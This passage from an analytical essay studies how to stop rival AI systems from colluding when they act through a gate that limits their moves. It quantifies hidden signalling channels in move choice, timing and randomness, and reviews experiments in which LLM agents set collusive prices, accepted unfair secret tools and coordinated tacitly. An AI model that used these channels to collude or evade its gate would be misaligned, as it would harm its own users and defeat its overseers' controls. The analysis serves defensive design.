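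For such cases the sides would probably want an emergency exception, which reopens the timing channel. With a daily window, a system can send at most 365 timing bits in a year. If it may also act three times a year at any minute it chooses, those three moves can carry about 54 more bits, an increase of 15 per cent. This may be tolerable. An exception with no limit on its use is much worse, because a system that could act or pass every second could send up to 86,400 bits a day. Two systems could also answer each other within seconds, so an exchange that would otherwise take months could finish in an afternoon.

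The exception leaks less if the system doesn't choose when to use it. In Gray's design, a random number determines when the processors may compete for the bus, and the programs can't influence it. In an emergency, people or a sensor could trigger the exception, provided neither AI system can influence them. This condition is hard to meet when the alarm is about the rival's own forces, because a colluding rival could set it off on purpose.

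Another option is for each system to file standing orders with the gate in advance, such as which patrol to send if a ship crosses a certain line. The gate carries out each order as soon as the event occurs, so the timing depends on the event and not on the system. The choice of order can still carry information. If there are four possible responses, a rival that can trigger the event learns up to two bits by seeing which response follows.

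## How much can still be signalled by choosing among the permitted moves?

A robot crossing a four-by-four grid of squares from the bottom-left corner to the top-right needs at least six steps, three right and three up. These can be taken in any order, so there are 20 equally short routes, and the robot's choice of route can tell an observer up to $\log_2 20$, or about 4.3 bits, without slowing the robot down. This is less than one bit per step because once the robot reaches the top or right edge, only one move still leads directly to the goal. Even a menu of two moves can therefore leave a lot of capacity for hidden signalling if a system uses it many times, and the system may be able to use much of that capacity without doing its task any less efficiently.

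Sokota and colleagues measured how much a computer player could convey through its choice of moves. Their sender had to do well in a game while a receiver, which saw all of its moves, tried to work out a randomly chosen message. In the grid game, the sender had up to eight steps to reach the far corner, which left time for a small detour. Allowing the detour raised the number of successful routes from 20 to 316, enough to encode 8.3 bits. The sender conveyed any one of 128 messages, or seven bits, with a perfect or nearly perfect score.

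The other two games were much longer. In one, the player balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. The sender conveyed a black-and-white image of 16 by 16 pixels (256 bits) with no wrong pixels and still got the highest possible score. In Pong, an early table-tennis video game, the sender could only move its bat up or down. It conveyed an image of 22 by 22 pixels (484 bits), again with no errors and no loss of score. Neither game had a move with no effect that the sender could have used for signalling.

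These averages come from only ten plays per setting, but luck can't explain them, since a receiver that guessed would have had less than one chance in $10^{77}$ of getting the smaller image right. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (Sokota, Sam and colleagues, 2024) reported substantially higher rates in the same kind of task, so these are not upper limits. For comparison, 100 offers from the 72-option fishing menu can carry at most 617 bits, and one game of Pong with a two-option menu carried more than three-quarters of that.

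### Why a good player has bits to spare

The cart player could send so much because the exact order of its pushes rarely matters. If the pole leans slightly to the left, the player can correct it now or a moment later. But when the pole is about to fall, only one push will save it, and a good player makes that push regardless of the message.

A receiver can learn from a move only to the extent that it couldn't have predicted the move. Adding this up over a whole game gives the limit:

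$$\text{information sent} \le \sum_t H(\text{move}_t \mid \text{everything the receiver saw before move } t)$$

A forced push adds nothing to this sum, so a cart player whose push is forced nine times out of ten can send at most 0.1 bits per move on average. Over a whole game, the limit is the highest total entropy the player's moves can have while still reaching a given score. The trade-off between payoff and entropy is the same as for a single move.

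A designer can estimate the residual capacity before a contest starts by training a player to be as unpredictable as possible while still reaching a certain score, then adding up the entropy of its moves. The estimate may be too low, because a more skilled player might find good moves that the test player missed.

Systems may also fail to use all the capacity they have. When Sokota and colleagues trained a sender by ordinary trial and error and paired it with a perfect receiver, it got its message across only slightly more than half the time when there were 128 possible messages. But language models can learn to signal without such training. In *Despite Instructions* (2026), Dineen, Ren and colleagues found that most of the model pairs they tested came to convey private information by choosing among four permitted sentences, although nobody had given them a code.

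### What random errors did

Sokota and colleagues also tested replacing some of the player's moves with random ones, which is the simplest countermeasure a gate could apply. Its effect was very different in the two games.

When 5 per cent of moves were random, the cart player still got the highest score, but the image arrived with some wrong pixels. In Pong, the image arrived intact, but the player's win rate fell to about 80 per cent. Sokota and colleagues suggest that the results differ because a random move does more harm in Pong and because Pong can carry more information. When half of all moves were random, both the play and the signal broke down in both games.

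Random errors are also an inefficient way to remove signalling capacity. If a gate replaces 5 per cent of choices between two moves with a coin toss, each choice can still carry up to 0.83 bits instead of one. Replacing half of them leaves up to 0.19 bits, but few systems could compete with that much interference. A designer would do better to interfere only where the choice has little effect on the result.

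### How two-way moves raise a team's score from 50 to 81 per cent

In these games the receiver only watches, but in a contest it also acts on what it learns. *Optimal Use of Communication Resources* (Gossner, Hernandez and Neyman, 2006) studies repeated games in which a better-informed player can pass information to its partner, possibly by accepting a lower payoff. In the simplest example, Alice and Bob guess coin tosses and win a round only if both are right. Only Alice knows the tosses in advance, and Bob sees her call and the toss only after each round. An AI system can be in a position like Alice's because it knows its own side's plans, such as where its patrols will go next week.

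The most they can win with signalling, compared with 50 per cent without it, follows from counting how much Bob learns.

Each toss contains one bit, so the $n$ tosses and Alice's calls together contain at least $n$ bits. Bob sees all of them, so he must learn at least one bit per round on average. If one of Alice's calls gives him information about a later toss, he learns less from that toss, but he has already learned that information from the call.

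Now suppose they win a share $x$ of the rounds. Once Bob has settled on his call, the round can go four ways, because the toss may or may not match his call and Alice's call may or may not match it. They win in only one of these four cases. Bob's average surprise is therefore at most

$$-x\log_2 x-(1-x)\log_2(1-x)+(1-x)\log_2 3$$

The first two terms are the information in whether they won. The last is the information in how they lost, which is at most $\log_2 3$ bits per loss because there are three ways to lose. The sum has to be at least one bit. At $x = 0.9$ it is only 0.63 bits, so they can't win 90% of the time. It equals one bit at $x = 0.8107$, the solution Finch (2014) gives for the same equation in *Online Matching Coins*.

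Alice and Bob can get as close to 81 per cent as they like if the game is long enough. *Optimal Use of Communication Resources with Markovian Payoff Functions* (Wittur, 2018) proved similar limits for some games in which a round's payoff depends on the round before, as it would in most real disputes.

At the optimum, the three ways of losing are equally likely, so Alice and Bob each call about one toss in eight wrongly. Alice sends Bob about 0.45 bits per round. Some of this signalling doesn't lose them any rounds, because she knows when Bob is about to call wrongly, and in those rounds her call can't change the result.

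The 81 per cent is a limit for very long games between partners who agreed on a strategy beforehand, but much simpler strategies in Finch's paper win 71 per cent. The signalling can also go both ways. In another version Finch describes, there are two coins, and each player has to guess one while knowing only the one their partner has to guess. They average 80 per cent, compared with 50 per cent without signalling.

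Hiding the results from Bob does not help. Cuff and Zhao showed that the best possible score stays the same if he sees Alice's calls but never sees the tosses and doesn't learn the score until the game is over.

### Four ways to shrink the remainder

A designer can reduce the remaining signalling capacity by fixing a rule for ties, having the gate choose at random, allowing fewer rounds, or showing the rival only totals. To compare these methods, suppose an AI system sends out 100 patrols during the fishing dispute, each from the eastern or the western harbour. On most days either harbour will do.

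| Arrangement | Most bits that 100 choices of harbour can carry |
|---|---|
| The system chooses freely | 100 |
| The system chooses freely, but sends only 50 patrols | 50 |
| The rival sees only the total from each harbour for every ten patrols | 34.6 |
| The rival sees only one total, at the end | 6.7 |
| A fixed rule sets the harbour, with up to five exceptions | 26.2 |
| The gate draws the harbour at random, with up to five exceptions | 5 |
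| A fixed rule or a random draw, with no exceptions | 0 |

### A fixed rule for ties

If a system may pick any of several equally good moves, shortening the menu elsewhere will not remove that choice. Tailor (2026), in *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents*, states that colluders who can choose freely among $M$ valid plans can send at least $\log_2 M$ bits through the choice. Tailor's remedy is a gate that accepts a message only if a small program can verify that it follows from the permitted inputs under fixed rules, including a rule for choosing between equally valid options. In the grid, the rule "go right whenever you can" cuts 20 routes to one. A designer can check what choice remains under such a rule by listing the outputs the gate could still produce, as *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) suggests.

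The main drawback of a fixed rule is predictability. If every patrol leaves from the eastern harbour, the other side can avoid it. Where surprise matters, as it does for patrols and inspections, a side may lose more by being predictable than it would have lost through the signalling.

The rule also depends on the gate knowing which moves are equal. The gate can look up a weather report, but it may have to ask the system how much a fishing zone is worth. A system that wants to signal can then choose whichever zone it likes and claim that it is slightly better. The rule doesn't stop a system from signalling with a move that is clearly worse. It would not have prevented T-Mobile's retaliatory bid on Columbia, for example, because that was not a choice between equal licences.

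Exceptions also leave room for signalling. Suppose the rule sends all 100 patrols from the east but lets the system override it up to five times, in case of storms. There are about 79 million ways to place up to five overrides, so the pattern can carry 26.2 bits. If the gate checks the weather and applies the exception itself, the system can't choose where the overrides fall.

Tailor's tests are consistent with this. Under the strictest settings, programs trained to recover hidden information from the accepted messages did no better than guessing. They did better in tests with a wider range of models and tasks, especially on planning and negotiation. This is discouraging because rival AI systems would mostly be planning and negotiating. Tailor also treats the programs' failures as evidence rather than proof that no hidden information got through, because a better program might succeed. Full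 verification took a median of 27.5 seconds per message, which is too slow for many uses but fast enough for a gate that releases moves once an hour.

### Letting the gate draw

The gate can avoid being predictable by choosing at random between moves that are about equally good. Each patrol is then equally likely to leave from either harbour, and the rival learns nothing about the system from seeing which harbour it uses.

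The gate, or someone else whom both sides trust, has to make the draw. If the system makes it, auditors cannot rule out a hidden message just by checking that it uses each harbour about half the time. *Embedding Information in Policy Randomness* (Chen and Gündüz, 2026) showed that a system can carry a message in its random choices without changing how often it makes each move in any situation. The technique was developed for benign purposes, such as marking a trained system so that its owner can identify it later. It requires the sender and receiver to share a source of random numbers, but two systems could have arranged this before the contest.

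A random draw also reduces how much the system can signal through overrides. Every override of a fixed rule stands out, but with a random draw the rival regularly sees patrols from both harbours and usually can't tell which ones the system chose. If the system has to decide on an override before it sees the draw, each override carries at most one bit, so five carry at most five bits instead of 26.2.

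Often only the system knows which moves are about equally good. The gate can then ask it to name several acceptable moves and pick one of them. If the system has to name at least $m$ of $k$ options and the gate draws evenly among them, the rival can learn at most

$$\log_2 k-\log_2 m=\log_2\frac{k}{m}$$

bits. With eight fishing zones and a list of at least four, that is one bit per round instead of three. The limit holds even if the system lies about which zones it wants, because two of the three bits come from the draw.

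The random draw costs the most when few options are good. Suppose the best four zones are worth $5.0 million, $4.9 million, $4.8 million and $3.0 million to one side. A draw among the four gives that side $4.425 million on average, $575,000 less than its first choice. A list of three would cost it only $100,000 on average but would let through 1.4 bits.

The draw also has to come after the system submits its list. If the system could predict the draw, it could choose a list that would produce the zone it wanted. If it could withdraw a list after seeing the result, it could keep trying until it got that zone. Tailor prevents such retries by linking its tie-breaking random numbers to a public source. That works when the valid options are fixed in advance, but when the system writes its own list, the gate needs numbers that nobody can know until the list is submitted.

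Random draws work badly when the value of one move depends on the others. A side that wants two neighbouring zones may have little use for two distant ones, even if each zone is worth the same by itself. The system would then have to submit whole plans as its options, and it might not have four good plans.

### Fewer rounds

Small leaks add up over a long contest. Tailor proves that if the leak in each round stays within a limit, given everything that came before, the whole contest leaks at most the sum of those limits, even if the colluders adapt to each other's earlier moves.

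Fewer rounds can also leave less free capacity in each move, as larger and smaller versions of the grid show:

| Grid | Steps | Shortest routes | Bits | Bits per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 by 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 4 by 4 | 6 | 20 | 4.3 | 0.72 |
| 8 by 8 | 14 | 3,432 | 11.7 | 0.84 |

Cutting the task from 14 steps to six removes 57 per cent of the steps but 63 per cent of the bits. In a longer task, the robot can put off a necessary step for longer, which gives it more freedom in the meantime. Contests with many small, reversible moves should therefore leave more free capacity per move than contests with a few decisive ones. The opposite is true of a bidder with a fixed sum to spend on signalling.

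Cutting rounds also makes honest mistakes harder to fix, because a player that can put off a correction can also recover from an error. The cart player could push the wrong way because another push soon followed. If a gate allowed one push where there used to be ten, the player would have little slack left for signalling, but it would also drop the pole more often. Cutting rounds makes most sense where the situation changes slowly and the system has time to work out each move properly.

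### Showing only totals

The gate can also carry out every move but tell the rival only the total over several rounds. Larrousse, Lasaulce and Bloch (2015), in *Coordination in Distributed Networks via Coded Actions with Application to Power Control*, provide the theory. They extended the analysis of Gossner and his co-authors to a partner who sees the informed player's moves imperfectly. Their example is a pair of radio transmitters. One knows how good the radio links will be and adjusts its power to hint at this, while the other can measure only the quality of the signal. They proved that

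$$I(X_0;X_2)\le I(X_1;Y\mid X_0,X_2)$$

Here $X_0$ is what only the informed player knows, $X_1$ is its move, $Y$ is what the partner sees of that move, and $X_2$ is what the partner does. $I$ is the mutual information, so the left side measures how much the partner's behaviour reflects the private knowledge. It can't exceed the information about the move that reaches the partner. The designer can control $Y$, but not what the informed player knows.

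Reporting only totals reduces $Y$ sharply. Ten choices between two harbours can produce 1,024 different sequences but only 11 totals, so the capacity falls from ten bits to 3.5. For 100 choices, it falls from 100 bits to 6.7. In an auction with two bidders, each can work out the other's bid by subtracting their own from the total, but a total of one side's moves over several rounds doesn't have this weakness.

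In the guessing game, for example, if Bob learned only how often Alice had called heads in each block of 100 rounds, he would get at most 0.067 bits per round. Even if Alice could send those bits without ever making a wrong call, Bob could be right in at most 65 per cent of rounds, so the pair could win no more than that, instead of 81 per cent.

The designer would also have to hide the score of each round. If Bob saw that he had called a toss correctly and they had still lost, he would know that Alice had called it wrongly. In a real dispute, results can reveal moves in many other ways. Even if the gate reports only monthly totals, the rival can still see on radar which harbour a boat came from, and its fishermen may notice which zones have become crowded. Reporting only totals therefore works best for moves with delayed or hidden effects, such as spending on equipment or dividing a budget.

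The honest user of the rival system also loses information. A commander who learns about ten patrols at once can't respond to the first, and may have to prepare for several possibilities that a single report would have ruled out. The gate also can't add up offers in a negotiation, because the other side has to see the exact offer to accept it. For negotiations, the designer has to rely on a short menu, few rounds and some control over how ties are broken.

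## Can AI systems collude when they can signal almost nothing?

Two AI systems can collude without any signals if each already expects the other to follow the same plan. Restricting them to a coarse menu of moves can block only the information they still need to exchange. They need almost no bits to settle on an obvious plan, but about ten to pick one from a thousand equally plausible plans.

### Why capacity misses short messages

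Capacity is a poor guide to such small amounts because it describes a rate over the long run. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, give the example of a channel that gets slower with every use. The first bit takes one tick of a clock, the second takes two, the third takes four, and so on. After $n$ uses, the sender has sent $n$ bits in $2^n-1$ ticks, so the capacity is

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{n}{2^n-1}=0$$

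Although the channel has a capacity of zero, it delivers a four-bit message in 15 ticks without errors. A channel that carries 100 bits in its first tick and only noise afterwards also has a capacity of zero.

Moskowitz and Kang therefore proposed a small message criterion to use alongside capacity. It defines what a system may leak by three numbers: the length of a message in bits, the time it takes to arrive, and its fidelity, meaning how accurately it gets through. The designer chooses the actual limits and should tighten them as the secrets become more sensitive. The official limits on bits per second include no such test.

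In the fishing dispute, the designer might want to stop either system from sending even one bit with more than 60 per cent accuracy in the first month. A two-option menu fails this test on the first move if the system can choose freely between the options.

Adding noise does little to block a message this short. If a gate replaces half of a system's choices between two options with coin tosses, the rival reads each choice correctly 75 per cent of the time. But if the system repeats the same signal in 11 choices, the rival can go with the majority and be right about 97 per cent of the time.

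### A pact that needs less than one bit

Suppose both systems would gain from prolonging the dispute. System A can start making offers that are slightly too tough to accept. If B is willing to collude, it will do the same. Otherwise, it will keep making reasonable offers, and A's users may notice that their system is preventing a settlement.

Say that a longer dispute is worth 1 to A and that exposure costs it 3. If A thinks B is willing with probability $q$, its average gain from starting is

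$$q-3(1-q)$$

which is positive when $q$ is above 75 per cent. If A already puts the chance at 80 per cent, perhaps because B is a copy of the same model, it needs no signal. If A starts from even odds, it needs only a hint from B that it can read correctly slightly more than 75 per cent of the time. Such a hint carries about 0.19 bits.

Better supervision raises the accuracy that A needs. If the penalty for exposure is 99 instead of 3, A has to be 99 per cent sure of B. Starting from even odds, this takes about 0.92 bits, which is less than the one bit carried by a choice between two equally likely moves. A limit on bits can therefore hardly make this pact impossible, though supervision can make it unattractive.

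### A pact that needs many bits

Suppose two AI systems, A and B, are to divide eight fishing zones, four each, for six months. There are 70 ways to divide the zones, so choosing one takes 6.1 bits. The fish move, so each week A needs two bits to tell B which of A's four zones matters most. It may also need one bit a week to signal whether B seems to have kept the bargain. In total, A would send about 84 bits over 26 weeks.

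With the 72-option menu and one offer a week, A could send at most 160 bits in that time, which is enough for the pact. An eight-option menu would limit A to 78 bits. If one offer is clearly the best each week, a bidder that can afford to lose an average of only 500 dollars per offer could send about 1.2 bits, even with the 72-option menu.

Colluders could manage with far fewer than 84 bits, though. If four zones lie near each coast, the division is obvious and takes no bits. The systems could take turns at the best zone instead of discussing it every week. A rival can also learn which zone a bidder wants from an ordinary bid, and a bidder can show displeasure through a retaliatory bid without using a code, as T-Mobile did when it bid on Columbia.

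But B cannot use a shared rule to learn something that only A knows, such as a change in the patrol plans of A's side. A coarse menu should therefore work best against pacts that depend on private, changing information.

### Do language models find the same answers obvious?

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested how well more than 20 models coordinate without communicating. In the simplest tasks, a model chose from a short list and scored only if its unseen partner chose the same item. The researchers took 28 such questions from an earlier experiment with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, and asked each question 90 times with the options in three random orders.

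The score is the chance that two randomly picked players give the same answer, multiplied by the number of options. Random choices score about 1. With five options, perfect agreement scores 5, and a score of 2.5 means two players match half the time. On the Nottingham questions, people who were trying to coordinate averaged 2.18. Llama models, paired with each other, averaged 2.50, and Qwen models averaged 2.14. On the Amsterdam questions, both model families did better than people.

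The models did worse where people relied on shared culture. Most people choosing among five times of the week picked Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. Among five prizes, people converged on money and scored 4.33, but the models often chose chocolate and scored 2.71. Simple instructions could close some of these gaps. Telling the models that they and their partner were from Nottingham led nearly all of them to choose Saturday night and raised the score to 4.74.

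More reasoning did not help. At higher reasoning settings, GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate argument and then picked the first option in the list, even though the order was random. A gate could exploit this by showing each system the menu in a different random order. This would not harm users, and it would stop the systems from using "pick the first one" as a shared rule, though they could still coordinate on an option that stands out because of its meaning.

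Aharon and colleagues also tested whether models could divide items without talking. Two players see discs of different values on a board, and each privately assigns every disc to one player or the other. If both assign a disc to the same player, that player gets its value. Otherwise, both lose a fifth of its value. Pairs of people earned about 51 points between them. When a language model was paired with recorded human choices, the pair earned about 61. A simple program that gave each disc to the nearest player earned 66 or 76 points, depending on which side it played.

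In the fishing dispute, "each side takes the zones nearest its own coast" is the same kind of rule. Dividing the spoils seemed to require a lot of signalling when the systems had to choose among 70 possible divisions, but with a map they may be able to settle on one without signalling. The game did not test whether two models would keep to the division when one of them could gain by breaking it.

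### Numbers with no agreed meaning

*When Numbers Start Talking* let GPT-4o agents send each other ten numbers a round, with no agreed meaning, before they chose whether to cooperate. The agents played four standard two-player games, and each agent was given either a cooperative or a selfish personality. For comparison, other pairs exchanged English messages, random numbers or nothing.

The numbers had small and uneven effects. In single-round games, they made no visible difference in Snowdrift, where each player would rather let the other cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and in Stag Hunt, where cooperating benefits a player only if the partner cooperates too, pairs with one cooperative and one selfish agent cooperated less when they exchanged ordinary decimal numbers. When agents exchanged decimal numbers over ten rounds, the course of their cooperation had a correlation of 0.49 with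 that of agents using English, only slightly higher than the 0.44 for agents that exchanged nothing.

The agents did settle on habits, often repeating numbers from the payoff table. In the ten-round version of Harmony, a game in which cooperating is always best, the number 5 made up 83 per cent of the decimal numbers they sent. When they had to use hexadecimal, a notation with 16 digits, the most common symbol made up only 12.5 per cent. The paper attributes the difference to the larger set of symbols.

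If that is right, a short menu could make a shared code easier to form while reducing how much information it can carry. But both notations can express any whole number, so the model may just be less familiar with hexadecimal. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, is also much weaker than today's best models, so its failure to gain much from the numbers is only mildly reassuring.

### When do agents use the opportunity?

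In their Colosseum audit, Nakamura and colleagues checked both what agents wrote and what they did. They gave two members of a cooperative team a secret channel but did not tell them to collude. With 11 of the 19 models, the pair gained an advantage over its teammates compared with runs without the channel. This is weak evidence, because chance alone would produce a gain in about half of the models. A language model that judged the messages found a clear increase in signs of collusion for only two models.

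When the researchers told the pair to maximise its joint reward, 15 of the 19 models gained an advantage. Luck would produce a result that strong only about 1 per cent of the time. Having a shared goal seems to have mattered more than having a channel. A model that refuses to collude may still have such a goal. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* reports that only two of twelve models turned down a secret tool described as unfair, and both accepted the same tool when the offer used neutral wording.

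In the audit's simulated hospital, some colluding groups included the agent that distributed supplies, while others contained only departments, which had fewer useful actions. Nakamura and colleagues measured regret, or how far an agent fell short of the best result it could have had given everyone else's choices. When the groups tried to help themselves without hurting the hospital's overall result, those with the supply agent averaged a regret of 0.02 to 0.08. Groups with only departments averaged 0.2 to 0.32, even though they could talk in secret.

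So agents may agree on a pact and still lack the moves to carry it out. This suggests that coarse menus could help prevent collusion, but the supply agent had more power as well as more options, so removing one powerful move may limit collusion more than removing many weak ones.

### Do copies collude more easily than different models?

Pricing experiments provide the most direct evidence. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, had four language models run four competing firms for 200 rounds. Each model was its provider's cheapest, with reasoning set as low as possible. The models were instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of coordination. They could not send messages, but they saw every firm's past prices. Each unit cost 1.00 to make, the competitive price was 1.33, and a monopolist would have charged 2.05.

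The table shows profits on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the monopoly level. A run counts as settled if prices barely changed in its last 50 rounds.

| Models running the four firms | Average profit score | Runs that settled, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 19 |
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 20 |
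| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 16 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 5 |

Copies of the same model can coordinate before any of them has made a move. In every run, every Gemini firm opened at exactly 3.00 and every Claude firm at exactly 2.50.

In 4 of the 20 all-Gemini runs, the firms agreed on a price of 3.00 and stayed there, although it was so high that customers left and each firm earned less than half of its competitive profit. The models described this as stable cooperation. The GPT firms' prices never settled and often drifted far above the monopoly level.

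Overall, the markets with copies scored 0.40 and the mixed markets 0.31, a difference that could be due to chance. The mixture of Gemini and Claude earned more than either model did with its own copies. The market with one of each model did much worse, but it included GPT, and none of the markets with GPT settled in more than 5 of 20 runs. Which models are in a market seems to matter more than whether they are identical.

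Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, reached a similar conclusion with two sellers that used an open reasoning model. Two patient sellers priced 22 per cent above the competitive level. The excess was still 21 per cent when a larger version of the model was paired with a smaller one, because the larger one led and the smaller one followed. It fell to 10 per cent when one seller cared only about the near future, and to 7 per cent when one had less access to the other's past prices. With five sellers it was 3 per cent, but in a dispute between two factions there is usually no way to add contestants.

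Shared training helps models choose the same item from a list. Aharon and colleagues found that models from one family matched more often than models from different families. Using different models should therefore give some protection against a pact that depends on a single obvious choice. The pricing results suggest that this protection is unreliable in a long contest, and that giving the systems different information or time horizons may work better.

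The sellers also needed few threats. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which planting worries about price wars in an agent's reasoning raised its prices, and takes this as a sign that such worries help cause the high prices. In Lee's markets, after round 30, Gemini and Claude lowered their own prices in response to a rival's new undercut only about a fifth of the time. Prices stayed high mostly because the firms had stopped changing them, so a pact between such models may need fewer bits for enforcement than the 84-bit example allowed.

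These experiments don't show how AI systems would behave if they were restricted to a coarse menu of moves. Lee's firms saw prices to the cent between 0 and 5, so each price could carry about nine bits of information. Only the identical opening prices are clearly free of signalling.

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) found that the way a company deploys a model can matter as much. Agents that set a price every round using a full record of their rivals' prices kept prices high when they faced each other. Agents that received only summaries of their own profits and revised their pricing at intervals moved towards competitive prices. This supports hiding individual moves and allowing fewer decisions, although the two groups also differed in how they expressed their prices.

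### Can a coarse menu help colluders?

A shorter menu could help AI systems collude because it has fewer candidates for a focal point and because any departure from an agreed move is at least one full step, which is hard to miss. Nasdaq dealers' avoidance of odd-eighth quotes suggests that these effects can be large.

*Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie and Schultz, 1994) examined 100 of the most actively traded Nasdaq stocks in 1991. For 70 of them, dealers almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, so the gap between the best buying and selling prices was at least 25 cents, when it could have been 12.5. Dealers in comparable stocks on the New York and American exchanges used all the eighths.

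Newspapers reported the finding on 26 and 27 May 1994. According to a companion paper by Christie, Harris and Schultz, dealers in Microsoft, Cisco and Amgen sharply increased their use of odd eighths on 27 May, and the average gap for those stocks fell by nearly half. The Justice Department sued 24 dealer firms in 1996, alleging that dealers had phoned colleagues who broke the convention and pressed them to stop. The firms settled and agreed to record some of their traders' calls. Dealers also paid about a billion dollars to settle an investor lawsuit.

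By avoiding odd eighths, the dealers made their menu coarser than the rules required. They gave up at most one bit per quote, and a single odd eighth on the screen exposed anyone who broke the convention. But they could also talk by telephone, so the case doesn't show that such a convention could last without direct communication. Nasdaq later moved to sixteenths and then to cents, and the gaps between buying and selling prices narrowed. New rules in 1997 also exposed dealers to competition from their customers' orders, so the narrowing can't all be attributed to the smaller price steps.

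The ends of a menu can also be focal points. In *Price Ceilings as Focal Points for Tacit Collusion*, Knittel and Stango (2003) examined American credit cards in the 1980s, when many states capped interest rates. They found that banks often colluded tacitly by charging exactly the cap, at least until the market became more national later in the decade. Without collusion, a cap above the competitive rate should have had no effect. A menu that stops at $4.9 million, or starts at $4.1 million, could provide a focal price in the same way. Perth's petrol companies similarly used the FuelWatch calendar as a focal point.

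### How large steps remove the reason to compete

Suppose a zone is worth $v$ to each of two bidders, and a coin toss settles ties. If both bid $b$, each expects to gain $(v-b)/2$. A bidder that raises its bid by one step $s$ wins for certain and gains $v-b-s$. The raise pays only if

$$s<\frac{v-b}{2}$$

Both bidders can therefore stop two steps below the zone's value, and neither has a reason to go higher. They need no signals, threats or trust. Smaller steps reduce this loss to the seller quickly, while the bits in each payment rise slowly:

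| Step between payments, from $4.1 to $4.9 million | Permitted payments | Most bits per payment | How far below the value both can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 9 | 3.2 | $200,000 |
| $10,000 | 81 | 6.3 | $20,000 |
| $1,000 | 801 | 9.6 | $2,000 |
| $1 | 800,001 | 19.6 | $2 |

Bichler and colleagues cite a proof of a similar limit for pricing algorithms that learn until they could not have gained by consistently replacing any one price with another. When the cheapest seller takes the whole market, the average profit of these algorithms falls to at most one step in the price grid, so making the steps ten times as large raises this limit tenfold.

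UCB, a method that favours options it hasn't tried much, kept prices near the top of the permitted range when it played against itself. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) shows that simple learners can settle on the higher, collusive price even when they have only two to choose from, which is about as coarse as a menu can be. Each learner updates its profit estimate only for the price it has just charged. If it has charged the high price only while its rival did too, its estimate for that price stays high and it eventually returns to it. When the learners updated both estimates at the same rate, they ended up at the low price.

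The range of permitted prices matters as well as the step between them. *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022) points out that high profits are unsurprising when most permitted prices are above the competitive one. But the algorithms also earned seemingly collusive profits when most permitted prices were worse for them than the competitive price, so the range doesn't fully explain the high profits.

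Finer prices don't guarantee competition either. They mostly restored it in the study by Cartea and colleagues, and *Algorithmic collusion in a two-sided market* (2024) cites an algorithm that could choose from a continuous range of prices and reached the competitive outcome. But *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) found that newer algorithms, which exploit the similarity between neighbouring prices, sometimes learned to collude much faster than older ones. In Lee's experiment, repeated one-cent cuts brought half of the all-DeepSeek markets close to the competitive price, while Gemini and Claude, which could make the same cuts, mostly stopped making them.

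Fixed times may have a similar drawback. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) finds that simple learners have more trouble settling on high prices when they update at different times, and suggests adding random variation to the update times. A gate could pick random times itself, though this would reduce predictability.

### Which effect is larger?

Finer grids let bidders signal at little cost again, which is why the FCC made its bids coarser. But a coarse grid can also help colluders, and which effect matters more depends on what limits the colluders.

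If rival AI systems don't know each other's plans, or have no obvious way to divide the gains, they need to exchange many bits to collude, so coarse steps should hinder them. This is more likely when the systems come from different developers, the terms keep changing and any code has to be invented during the contest. If the terms are already obvious and only the temptation to outbid each other keeps the systems competing, coarse steps should help them collude. This is most likely with copies of one model in a long contest with visible moves. The size of the steps may hardly matter for a pact to prolong the dispute, since the systems need less than one bit whether the steps are coarse or fine.

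For the fishing auction, $10,000 steps look better than $100,000 ones. The smaller steps add 3.1 bits to each payment but cut the amount that two bidders can hold back without signalling from $200,000 to $20,000. Whole-dollar steps would cut that amount by only about another $20,000 and add 13.3 more bits, most of which bidders could use at almost no cost. The best step size will vary, but the largest one users can tolerate is not the safest choice.

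A designer can sometimes avoid the trade-off by rounding what the rival sees instead of what the system may bid. The gate could accept exact sums, use them to decide who wins, and publish only a rounded price. Bidders could then outbid each other by a dollar but not see each other's last digits. The result would still reveal who won, but with two bidders that gives away at most one bit per zone. Like reporting only totals, this doesn't work for negotiations.

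Another option is to give the two sides different menus. If A may bid $4.10 million, $4.20 million and so on, while B may bid $4.15 million, $4.25 million and so on, they can never tie. The losing bidder has a reason to go higher as long as its next permitted bid is below the zone's value, so the resting point two steps down disappears. Each payment still carries only about three bits. This appears to be untested with AI systems, and it would not stop them from taking turns to win.

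## How much competence does a coarse menu cost?

A coarse menu reduces competence only slightly when each move sets a single quantity and small errors do little harm. A few well-placed options then perform almost as well as an unlimited choice. The reduction can be much larger if one move has to settle many things at once, if the situation needs a move that nobody thought to list, or if a slight disadvantage is enough to lose.

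### Rounding a single quantity

Suppose the best share of a patrol fleet to send out is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A menu divides this range into $k$ equal intervals and permits only their midpoints, so the system picks the midpoint nearest to the best share. Its error is equally likely to be anything from $-1/(2k)$ to $1/(2k)$, which makes the mean squared error

$$k\int_{-1/(2k)}^{1/(2k)}x^2\,dx=\frac{1}{12k^2}$$

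| Options | Bits opened | Mean squared error | Share of the one-option error that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0833 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.0208 | 25% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.0052 | 6.3% |
| 8 | 3 | 0.0013 | 1.6% |
| 16 | 4 | 0.0003 | 0.4% |

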